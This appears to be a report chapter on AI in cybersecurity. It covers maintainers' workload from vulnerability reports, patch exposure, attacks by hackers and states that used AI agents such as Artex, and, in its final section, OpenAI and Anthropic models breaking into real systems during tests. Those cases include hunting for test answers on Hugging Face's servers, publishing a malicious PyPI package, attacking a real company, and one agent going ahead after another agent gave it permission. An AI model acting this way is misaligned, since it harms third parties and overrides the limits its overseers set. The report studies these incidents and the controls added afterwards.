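OpenAI could assign paid staff to a report that arrived with proof. Open-source maintainers often receive reports that are wrong, and have fewer people to check them. Daubois (2026), a member of PHP's security team, wrote in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that between 1 July and mid-October the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that described no vulnerability, duplicated another report or did not work when the team tried them. More reports were still waiting. Daubois said that AI had made reports much easier to write, but that ruling out a false one took as long as confirming a real one.

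If a share p of reports are real and each report takes m minutes to check, maintainers spend m / (60 × p) hours checking reports for every real flaw they find.

Of the 121 reports in PHP's figures, 15, or about 12%, led to a published vulnerability. If each report took 90 minutes to check, the team would spend about 182 hours, or 12 hours for each real flaw. If 94% of the reports were real, as in Anthropic's reviewed findings, the time per flaw would fall to 1.6 hours. The 12% figure probably understates the share of real flaws a little, because some of the duplicates described real flaws that the team already knew about.

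Better reports therefore save a lot of time, but someone still has to repair each flaw. If writing, testing and releasing a patch takes another eight hours, the total per real flaw falls from about 20 hours to just under 10. A volunteer with ten hours a week could then repair about one flaw a week. If three real ones arrive each week, the backlog grows by about 100 a year, even though almost every report is correct. Eight hours is optimistic for a difficult flaw, as PHP's ten weeks of work show.

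If each of Anthropic's 3,225 direct reports also takes 90 minutes to check, checking them all would take roughly 4,800 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. The maintainers of hundreds of projects share this work, and some asked for unreviewed reports, but many have other jobs.

Maintainers use AI to reduce their workload. PHP's team uses OpenAI's Daybreak Red to test whether a reported attack works and to group reports with the same cause. A person still makes every decision and writes or reviews every patch. The team also asks anyone who finds a flaw with AI to reproduce it before reporting it, which moves some of the checking back to the person who benefits from the find.

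### From working exploit to installed patch

The wholesaler is exposed from when an attacker has a working exploit until the patch is running on the wholesaler's server. If the exploit is ready on day X and the wholesaler installs the patch on day I, it is exposed for I − X days, or zero if it installs the patch before the exploit is ready.

Suppose the wholesaler always takes 20 days to install a patch, because it updates its website only during monthly maintenance.

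| When attackers have a working exploit | When the wholesaler installs the patch | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days after the patch comes out | 20 days after | 0 |
| 1 day after | 20 days after | 19 |
| 4 days before | 20 days after | 24 |
| 1 day after | Never | Every day until the site closes |

The wholesaler behaves the same way in the first two cases. It was safe when attackers needed a month to study a patch, but AI makes it unsafe by cutting that time to a day. The third case uses the dates from PHP2Shell and pessimistically assumes that Amazon's decoy recorded a working exploit on 17 October rather than a failed attempt.

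The longer a site stays exposed, the greater its risk of a break-in, though the amount depends on how many attackers are looking. If the chance were 1% a day, the risk would be about 17% over 19 days (1 − 0.99^19) and about 60% over 90 days. The real chance for a typical PHP site in October was probably far lower, because few successful attacks came to light. It could rise if somebody publishes an exploit that works on most servers.

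The users who are slowest to install a patch account for most of the total exposure. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 websites need a patch, and an exploit appears on the day the patch is released. Half of the sites install the patch after one day, 300 install it after 30 days, and 200 never do. Over 180 days, the sites are exposed for a combined 45,500 days, and the 200 that never update account for 36,000 of them.

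If AI helped the developers release the patch a day earlier, the 800 sites that update would save one day each, less than 2% of the total. Persuading half of the 200 laggards to update after 30 days would save 15,000 days, or about a third. AI companies have mostly advertised finding flaws and writing patches faster, but automatic updates and replacing unsupported systems may protect more people.

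### Security proofs for 123 libraries

Another approach is to prove that software is free of a whole class of flaws. On 22 October, the day after the PHP release, Anthropic announced such a project with its partner Theorem in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Claude wrote mathematical proofs about the security of 123 open-source libraries, and sometimes had to fix bugs before a proof would succeed.

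Ordinary testing runs a program on many inputs but can miss one that exposes a flaw, while a proof covers every input within its stated limits. For example, there are 256^100 possible 100-byte messages, far too many to test, but a proof can show that a program reading them stays within its own memory at every step, whatever the message contains.

A separate program checks every line of reasoning in Claude's proof, so users only need to trust that program and the description of what Claude proved, not Claude itself. That makes a proof much stronger evidence than a model's opinion that code looks safe.

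Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system. Few projects could devote that much labor to proofs, so a model that can write them for 123 libraries could bring verification to software whose maintainers would never have considered it.

The proofs have narrow limits, however. One example covers only test programs that run one task at a time on RISC-V processors, and it rules out memory crashes only for inputs up to a fixed size. A proof about memory also would not rule out the flaw in the wholesaler's invoice page, which uses memory correctly but shows an invoice to the wrong shop. Somebody would have to state the rule that each shop may see only its own invoices before a model could prove that the page follows it.

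The two PHP flaws were memory errors, the kind these proofs are meant to rule out. But PHP is much larger than a typical library and has to work with many add-ons from other developers. Success with 123 libraries is promising for similar software, but it doesn't show that a proof for PHP is close.

### Whether fixes keep pace with finds

Anthropic's open-source reports have the best figures for comparing flaws found with flaws fixed. The May numbers below come from the Cloud Security Alliance and the November numbers from Anthropic. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, made its own count about five months after Glasswing began.

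| | 22 May | About early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 202 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | About 2,100 | 4,458 |

Maintainers are patching flaws faster. They patched about 100 between May and September and more than 400 in the following two months. But reports of new flaws grew just as quickly, with between six and seven for each patch in both periods, and the number of reported flaws without a patch roughly tripled.

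The share of reports patched is low partly because more than half of them were less than about two months old in November. But even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by September, maintainers would have resolved only about 27% of the reports they had received by then. Some of the rest may be false positives or harmless, and maintainers may have fixed others without telling Anthropic. Those explanations would have to account for a very large share of the reports for repairs to be keeping up.

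Well-staffed organisations can fix flaws faster. OpenAI closed its own flaw in 14 hours because it controlled the affected system and did not need millions of users to install a fix. The shortage of repair work is worst in small open-source projects and in companies that, like the wholesaler, depend on those projects but rarely pay for them.

The backlog could eventually shrink if old software contains a limited number of flaws and AI finds most of them. PHP gives little reason to expect this soon. Developers and several security firms examined its code closely for months before the October release, but within a month seven more critical flaws needed repair.

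## How hackers and governments have used AI in real attacks

By late 2026, investigators had recovered records of AI agents breaking into government ministries and companies. But nobody had shown that AI was used in two of the autumn's most striking attacks, the theft from Binance and the tampering with European supermarkets' refrigerators.

### How investigators detect AI

If intruders reach the food wholesaler's accounts server, the security firm that cleans up afterwards could look for several kinds of evidence of whether an AI agent helped the intruders.

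| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company's logs | What the attacker asked for and how the model responded | They cover only that company's models, and may not show whether the attack worked |
| Captured tools and transcripts | Which AI tools the attackers had, and sometimes every instruction they gave | The attackers may have had a tool without using it in this break-in |
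| Speed | That nobody typed the commands by hand | An ordinary script can be just as fast |
| Traces in code | That a model probably wrote a program | People copy and edit AI-written code, and much of it never harms anyone |

An AI company's logs are usually the best evidence of how attackers used its model, but only the company can read them. A gang that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no logs with any company.

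Anthropic has studied a year of cases in which its models were misused. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted these cases using ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. They questioned whether a group's technical sophistication or range of techniques shows how dangerous it is. Their doubt makes sense if a model can supply skills that its user lacks. However, a company that studies misuse of its own models will miss attackers who use other models or avoid detection.

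Speed is weaker evidence that an attacker is using an AI agent. CrowdStrike found that one group's AI tool issued more than 1,500 commands an hour, about 37 times as many as a person would, according to bangkokbiznews' *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026). But a simple script can check web addresses just as fast. After a failure, a simple script stops or repeats itself, while an agent reads the error and tries something else. A person would do that too, so an attacker who is both very fast and good at adapting is more likely to be using an agent.

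The faster sale of access to hacked networks, which Francis deSouza of Google Cloud described, isn't necessarily evidence that criminals are using AI. *Attackers Went Agentic First*, by the security company Binary Defense, cites figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, showing that the median handover time fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Binary Defense attributes the drop to sellers who began installing the buyer's malicious software before the handover, a change in business practice that doesn't require AI.

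Traces in code can show that AI was used even where no attack succeeded. Hundreds of supposed exploits for the two PHP flaws appeared within days of the October patches. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026).

### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In November 2025, Anthropic said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its AI to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that people did only 10% to 20% of the work, according to The Star. The company called this the first reported cyberattack in which AI had gathered sensitive information with limited human help.

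The evidence that AI took part is strong, because Anthropic could see what its own model had done. The percentage is harder to interpret. If a model sends 900 commands while a person makes 100 decisions about which victims to pursue and what to steal, the person has done 10% of the steps, but those may be the most important ones. Anthropic also said at the time that only a few attempts succeeded and that Claude sometimes invented login details.

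The attribution to the Chinese state is Anthropic's own judgement. An AI company can see how someone uses an account, but it normally needs other evidence to work out which government, if any, that person works for.

As late as April 2026, this was still the only known attack driven largely by an AI agent, but more cases soon followed. In June, testimony published by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described agents that a suspected Chinese-linked group had used against Asian technology companies. One agent stored what it had learned and chose its next tool on its own.

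### Vapor Panda's 11 days

The best-documented case of 2026 involves Vapor Panda, CrowdStrike's name for a Chinese espionage group first identified in 2021. The group used Artex, a free program that coordinates AI agents for security testing. Artex contains no AI model, so users have to connect it to one.

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes attacks on several high-value targets that began on 17 October. Over the next 11 days, VAPOR PANDA used a single Artex control server against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and 19 American organisations in industries such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear power, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026).

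CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders were active inside nine of these targets, or fewer than 5%, and saw them trying passwords at 12 or more others. CrowdStrike said the group got far into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, probably compromised a third, and got into an interior ministry in the Middle East, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026).

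CrowdStrike learned so much because the hackers carelessly let their control server sometimes expose its files to the internet. It recovered tools, lists of targets and transcripts of the agents at work. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in the transcripts, a person steps in at decision points with instructions in Chinese. The agents divided up the work, shared what they had learned and switched to another approach when one failed.

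Artex ran mostly on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's access rules would not have stopped most of this work. The group also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

In one break-in, the agents that planned the attack read about 1.4 billion tokens. That would cost $420 at an assumed price of $0.30 per million tokens, or $11,200 before discounts at the $8 per million that Anthropic charges for Mythos 5.2. A government could afford either, but a small criminal gang would have good reason to choose the cheaper model even if Anthropic let it use Mythos.

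The attribution to China is less certain than the use of AI. The instructions in Chinese suggest a Chinese speaker, but not necessarily one who works for the state. The intruders also installed BloodAlchemy, a program derived from ShadowPad, which several China-linked groups have used. CrowdStrike has followed Vapor Panda for years and can compare the attack with earlier ones. But Bot Mutiny found no confirmation from a government or a victim in CrowdStrike's report or the news coverage it reviewed. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks.

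### Who else used Artex

Hackers began misusing Artex within weeks of its release on 26 July. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI said malicious use had begun by at least August and listed targets in industries including finance, energy and healthcare, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026).

Microsoft linked a series of attacks to Storm-0940, a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted hundreds of organisations, according to *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026). The intruders compromised an online backup service run by ConnectWise, an IT software supplier, and then tried to log in to more than 2,250 customer accounts. Microsoft said the intruders sometimes gained powerful account privileges in less than three hours.

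Another campaign took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. CrowdStrike's *Counter Adversary Operations* page attributes it to an unknown attacker. Although Artex originated in China, its users are not necessarily Chinese.

The FBI's alert adds official support to these reports, but most of its details about particular cases come from companies such as Microsoft and CrowdStrike, so it is only partly independent confirmation.

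In late October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised companies on dealing with break-ins by Artex and similar tools. A month earlier, the group had reported that the most advanced attackers were beginning to move from simple prompts to agents. Google has seen both profit-seeking criminals and suspected Chinese spies experimenting with these tools, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026).

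The developer tried to withdraw Artex on 8 October, saying it was for learning, research and authorised testing. Vapor Panda's campaign began nine days later. People had already copied the code, and the security company ReversingLabs later identified 11 families of modified versions. A paid edition was also circulating.

One altered copy contained a back door that let outsiders control the computer running it. People had downloaded this copy about 9,000 times, and 62 Artex installations on the internet were running it in early November. No public report shows that anyone had used the back door, but anyone who did could attack a company from another hacker's machine, and investigators might blame the wrong group.

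Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America that used a different AI tool, CyberStrikeAI. The attackers broke in by hand, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. They then installed an agent, which sped up their work inside the network, and it took three to four days to gain control of the network's most powerful accounts.

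Kaspersky linked the campaign to a Chinese speaker but not to any known group. Its evidence was comments in the code, the use of a Chinese internet service and the hours at which the attackers restarted their server. Any one of these clues could be a coincidence or a deliberate trick. Together they make it fairly likely that a Chinese speaker was involved, but they don't show who the attackers worked for.

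### An attack with nobody directing it

On 16 November, Google reported what it believed was the first cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish. In earlier cases, people still made some decisions during the attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) presents the case as part of a wider move to systems with several AI agents.

The attackers called their system exploit_agent. It watched for patches to popular web software, worked out which flaw each patch fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Google found the system on a server the attackers had left exposed, along with data stolen from victims. This data suggested the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

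This is good evidence that the attackers had built an automated system, but how much damage the system did by itself is less clear. A comment in one of its files called it a "pilot". The server also held ordinary scripts for guessing passwords and keeping access to hacked websites, so some of the stolen data may have come from those. "Without a human in the loop" describes only the attack itself, since people still built the system and decided what it should do.

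The attribution is based on Russian-language comments in the code, and Google did not name a group or government. People in many countries speak Russian, and programmers can copy comments along with other people's code.

People did 10% to 20% of the work in the 2025 campaign and none in the later one, but these figures don't establish a steady trend because the tasks were different. Attacking any website that runs a certain program is easier to automate than spying on a particular ministry.

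### The warning about industrial controllers

On 19 August, the US National Security Agency and other federal agencies warned that attackers were preparing to target Siemens industrial controllers, small computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves (NSA, 2026). The attackers were using AI to write exploit scripts, which they disguised as monitoring tools. The sectors at risk included energy, water, food production and chemicals.

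The activity behind the agencies' warning of "an active threat" was mainly searching, developing tools and testing them on controllers, with no confirmed destructive attacks, according to a summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University. An attacker who can change a controller's settings could still do serious harm later. *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks* (Paganini, 2026) says the warning covered every generation of the Siemens S7 series, including safety controllers.

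The agencies, quoted by Breached.company (2026), said AI had dramatically cut the skill and time needed to write these scripts. This could matter more for industrial equipment than for websites, because fewer hackers know how to program industrial equipment. Scripts alone are weaker evidence of AI use than Vapor Panda's transcripts, although government agencies may have intelligence they cannot publish.

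TechRadar noted that the attackers' identity was unknown, and the warning did not name a state. In April, EPA's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) had blamed Iranian-affiliated hackers for attacks that disrupted American infrastructure through internet-connected controllers, including ones made by Rockwell Automation. That does not establish that Iran was also behind the August activity, since attackers in many countries could be interested in such equipment.

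### The Binance theft

The theft from Binance was much larger than any loss in the cases above, but the evidence that AI was involved is much weaker. According to EconoTimes, Binance put its losses at about $6.3 billion and said someone may have compromised an engineer's laptop to make the withdrawals. It found no evidence that its wallets' secret keys had leaked.

Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, found that the thieves had probably used automation to move the money and hide their tracks, Sabin reported. Analysts can detect automation because most cryptocurrency transfers are recorded publicly. If thousands of transfers follow each other within seconds, a program almost certainly made them.

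That program could be a simple script with no AI. If thieves split $6.3 billion into 10,000 equal transfers, it would only have to repeat a $630,000 transfer. Evidence of AI would have to come from something else, such as a captured transcript or an AI company's logs. The theft and the movement of the money are also separate steps, so proof that AI helped move the money would not show that it helped steal it.

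The FBI publicly attributed the theft to North Korea. Its accusation is firmer than outside commentators' suspicions because it can draw on evidence that private companies don't have. Binance promised to publish a report on the incident, which may explain how the thieves got in. By 1 November, Binance had covered about 95% of the estimated loss, though not necessarily by recovering the stolen money, and said it would not pass the cost on to users.

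### The refrigeration attacks

In one night in early November, hackers raised the temperature in refrigeration systems at dozens of European grocery stores, spoiling food. The attacks also affected French blood banks. Despite their speed and scale, no clear evidence connects the attacks to AI, or even to automation.

A small group could reach many refrigerators in simpler ways. Suppose 40 shops use the same remote-control system, and changing the temperature in each takes ten minutes. One person would need nearly seven hours, and four people could finish in under two. If the shops share a central control panel, one person could do it in minutes. Investigators would need to know how the shops' systems were connected before they could infer anything from the number of victims.

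Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior official in the FBI's cyber division, told Sabin that the attacks looked like the work of a state and that Russia was "a reasonable first suspect" because they were concentrated in Europe. The security company SentinelOne found that Russian-aligned hackers had claimed earlier attacks on European refrigeration. These are reasons to investigate Russia, but hackers from many countries could attack European shops, and hackers sometimes exaggerate what they have done.

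Iran is another suspect. American investigators reportedly suspected it of tampering with freezers on military bases during the summer, and some observers saw possible Iranian links to the European attacks. Two countries are under suspicion and there is no public proof against either, so the attribution is weaker than in any of the other cases where investigators have named a suspect.

### Faster attacks and new kinds of attack

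Most of the documented cases show attackers using familiar methods faster or against more targets. Google said "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", with attackers still using stolen passwords and attacking unpatched systems, for example. CrowdStrike likewise thought Artex had let a small Vapor Panda team pursue more targets, without a wholesale change in the team's mission.

AI agents can do a lot of harm even if they are less skilled than the people they replace, because they can attack more targets. Suppose a team attacks 20 organisations a month by hand and gets into 15% of them, or three. With agents, it attacks 200 and gets into only 4.5%, but that is nine organisations, three times as many.

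Speed also makes some old methods more dangerous. In a case Google described in September, attackers used agents to compromise a cloud system and then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details, all in less than six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. A company that checks its alerts only once each morning could fail to notice such an attack until it was over.

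Companies disagree about how much skill attackers still need. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that these tools lower the skill required. The incident-response firm Arete studied an AI-assisted campaign against firewalls and concluded that AI can make large attacks more efficient but does not replace technical skill. Both could be right, since a beginner can probably start an automated scan, but Vapor Panda's operators made important decisions and gave the agents information that the agents could not have found themselves.

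There are a few signs of new kinds of attack. Google has described PromptSpy, malware that uses an AI model to interpret what is happening on the victim's machine and choose its next commands. Traditional malware mostly follows instructions written in advance. If PromptSpy behaves differently on each machine, security software that looks for a fixed series of commands may miss it. The campaign Kaspersky studied was more conventional in this respect, because the program on the victim's computer only carried out orders from the attackers' server.

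Attackers have also begun to steal access to companies' AI accounts. Google's researchers found that hackers were targeting AI systems to steal credentials and take over the cloud services behind them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CrowdStrike reported that in another campaign, criminals sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes. Stolen AI accounts are unusually useful because hackers can use them to attack others while the victim pays for the requests.

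The automated system Google found on the exposed server may be the most important change. Criminals have studied patches for years, but a person normally had to write each exploit and start the attack. If such systems become reliable, attackers could use every suitable patch to develop and launch an attack at any hour, including patches for obscure programs that a human team would ignore.

### How common AI-assisted attacks are

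Most figures on the trend come from companies that sell security products, and they measure different things.

| Figure | Who collected it | What the collector sells |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attacker activity rose 89% in 2025 | CrowdStrike | Security software and services |
| Attackers have a working exploit for 88% of vulnerabilities within 48 hours of disclosure | CrowdStrike | Security software and services |
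| Attackers used 22 zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 a month earlier in the year and eight a month in 2025 | Google | Cloud computing and security services |
| More than 22 million posts mentioned criminal AI tools in the first half of 2026 | Flashpoint | Threat intelligence |
| People made 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, out of more than a million | FBI | Nothing |

The first figure, a rise of 89%, comes from CrowdStrike (2026). It is hard to interpret without the starting number, because it could mean going from 100 cases to 189 or from 10,000 to 18,900.

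George Kurtz said in December that almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike tracks now involve AI, but that share depends on what counts as involvement. Suppose a company studies 1,000 attacks and finds that attackers used a chatbot to improve a phishing email in 480 of them, and that an agent carried out most of the break-in in another 20. The company could truthfully report that AI played a part in 50% of attacks or that it carried out most of the break-in in 2%. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said in September that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If he is right, it will be more useful to record what AI did in each attack than to count how many attackers used it.

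CrowdStrike has also described one of its figures in two ways. In its August announcement, it said that alerts set off by AI agents *grew* 2.5 times as fast as those set off by people. In another document, it said that agents were now setting off alerts at 2.5 times the *rate* of people. Under the first description, alerts from people might have risen from 100 to 110 and alerts from agents from 10 to 12.5, so agents would still cause only about a tenth of the total. Under the second, agents would cause more than 70%.

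SecurityBrief Asia reported the 48-hour figure, which CrowdStrike attributed largely to AI. It also reported in the same article that organisations had registered more than 43,000 vulnerabilities so far that year. If 88% of those had working exploits within two days, that would be about 38,000 vulnerabilities. The percentage probably applies to a smaller group, such as vulnerabilities that attackers chose to exploit. Even then, the food wholesaler would be at risk because it updates its website only once a month.

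Google's zero-day figures are clearer, but they count every zero-day that attackers are known to have used, whether or not AI helped find it. August is also only one month, and the evidence of a lasting change will be much stronger if the monthly total stays near 22 for the rest of the year.

Flashpoint's figure comes from SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026). It measures interest better than attacks, since a post could be an advertisement, a complaint or a question from someone who never commits a crime. Flashpoint also found that many of the tools had moved out of public view, so the number of posts could fall while more criminals use AI.

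AI-related complaints made up about 2% of all complaints to the FBI in 2025 and $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses, or about 4%, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). The FBI's report found that AI-related losses were rising, according to The Dallas Morning News (2026). The FBI doesn't sell security products, but its figures probably understate AI's share because victims often cannot tell whether a criminal used AI. The complaints also cover many kinds of online crime, especially fraud, so they provide little evidence about break-ins by spies.

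There is no good single measure of how quickly attackers spread after they get in. Google reported that one group gained deep access in 15 minutes, Microsoft reported some attacks that took under three hours, and Kaspersky's took days. Each company measured a different stage, and very fast attacks are more likely to attract attention. These examples show what attackers can do, but calculating an average would also require data from ordinary break-ins.

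### Old passwords and exposed machines

Neglected basic security explains much of the harm in these cases. Vapor Panda's operator gave its AI agent keys from 2022 that staff at a Greek government body had probably never changed, and the keys helped the group get into the body's email. AI may have helped the group use the keys quickly, but they would have been useless if staff had replaced them in the previous four years.

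Exposed equipment is a similar problem. The attackers in the August warning searched the internet for industrial controllers that owners had left reachable or had not properly separated from other systems. Mike Searight, an adviser to the security company Elisity, told Sabin that the refrigeration attacks reminded him of the summer's attacks on American water systems, because "nobody looked until it made the news". Elisity sells products that separate parts of a network, so he has an interest in this argument, but the exposed controllers are evidence for it.

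Like the NCSC, Google found that current AI tools are easy to notice. It said they "trade stealth for velocity", leaving unusual traffic and traces in code. But agents still help attackers by making forgotten keys and unpatched systems easier to find.

Basic precautions do less against zero-days but can still limit the damage. If the wholesaler's web server cannot log in to its accounts server, an intruder who uses a zero-day on the website has to find another way to reach the customer records. The wholesaler could also list its passwords and access keys and replace the old ones. For a company with a handful of servers, that might take a few days and would not require buying a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

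## Break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models

In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into the computer systems of real organisations without permission. The companies had given the models exercises to complete, but the barriers meant to confine them to those exercises failed. Unlike the attacks by criminals and spies, these had no hostile user behind them.

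| When | Model | What it got into | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations' systems | Anthropic, in August |
| April to July | Claude Opus 4.7 | A company's database | Anthropic, in July |
| April to July | Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's database | Anthropic, in July |
| April to July | Anthropic research model | A company's web application | Anthropic, in July |
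| June | OpenAI agent | An Australian government statistics portal | OpenAI, apparently |
| July | OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face |

### Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using ExploitGym, the test in which a model must exploit a known flaw and retrieve a hidden code. It had reduced the models' safeguards to test the limits of their abilities. Some agents looked for the test's answers on the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI (2026) said the agents went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

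Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report later said the agents had run their own code on 41 production servers and taken full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents therefore had far more access than they used. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists.

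The agents also entered a customer's application on Modal's cloud platform and used four accounts on other services. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, partly through its own AI monitoring, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. The people who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp how serious the problem was.

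The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the hidden code but believed they also had to prove they had used the intended flaw, which OpenAI's version of the test did not check. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the break-in, 93% were among those 198. Agents that could not solve a task rarely gave up, and some took bigger and bigger risks.

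Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and declined to join in. Another wrote that it should not harm real systems, but went ahead after a different agent told it to. This is a concern for companies that run several agents on their networks, because an agent that accepts permission from another agent may ignore limits set by a person.

OpenAI locked away the research model and paused some training of models it meant to release. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive a severe alert must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated the models' behaviour separately and published their own report.

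### The Australian government portal

On 24 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal in June. The portal publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and the agent reached both public and non-public files, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*. Albanese said there was no evidence that it had accessed personal information.

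OpenAI was running training exercises to rate its models' performance at the time. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* reported that the company alerted the government through a public inbox. Albanese's description of the breach is fair, even though the known harm was small. A company that enters a government system by accident should confirm that someone responsible for that system has received the warning.

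The public learned of the breach about three months after it happened, and OpenAI may not have been responsible for all of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported on emails and texts showing delays within the government as well.

OpenAI apologised and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary hearing in October. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) referred to more than one website, but the Medicare portal is the case Albanese described. The June breach happened before OpenAI introduced its new controls, so it is not evidence that those controls failed.

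CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) suggested that the breach could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. This is true only if attacks directed by people don't count, since Chinese hackers had already used Claude against government agencies in 2025.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found three incidents, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise built by Irregular, and Anthropic had incorrectly told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

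Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm of the three. The fictional company it was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one, and in four runs the model attacked the real one. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware. The model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

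The third model, which Anthropic used only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic told Irregular and tried to tell all three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

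Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it said they were closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude had believed the targets were simulated. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. It now thinks Claude interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and was reckless in pursuing its task.

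To test this, Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous. This undermines the explanation that Claude simply made an honest mistake. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July, because the model usually continued when Anthropic reran its case.

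Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the changes the company had made by the end of August. An automated monitor now ends a test if a model tries to leave its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. Outside testers must check that each exercise is solvable, state which targets are allowed and watch the tests as they run. The rules are sensible but late, since human penetration testers would have expected most of them years ago.

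Anthropic warns shareholders about the same danger in its prospectus. It says that misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, could lead to "models operating outside of our intended controls" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also says that people or models "have been" able to get around its safeguards (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*). This wording acknowledges that it has already happened, whereas companies often describe a risk as hypothetical even after it has occurred.

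### Who is responsible

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was involved. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he believed there had been "no malicious intent". The case is likely to raise questions about liability and when companies must disclose such incidents, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

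Hacking laws generally punish people who intend to get into a system without permission, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have intended that. A victim would probably have a better chance suing the developer for carelessness. In *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore asked whether existing laws were fit for such cases.

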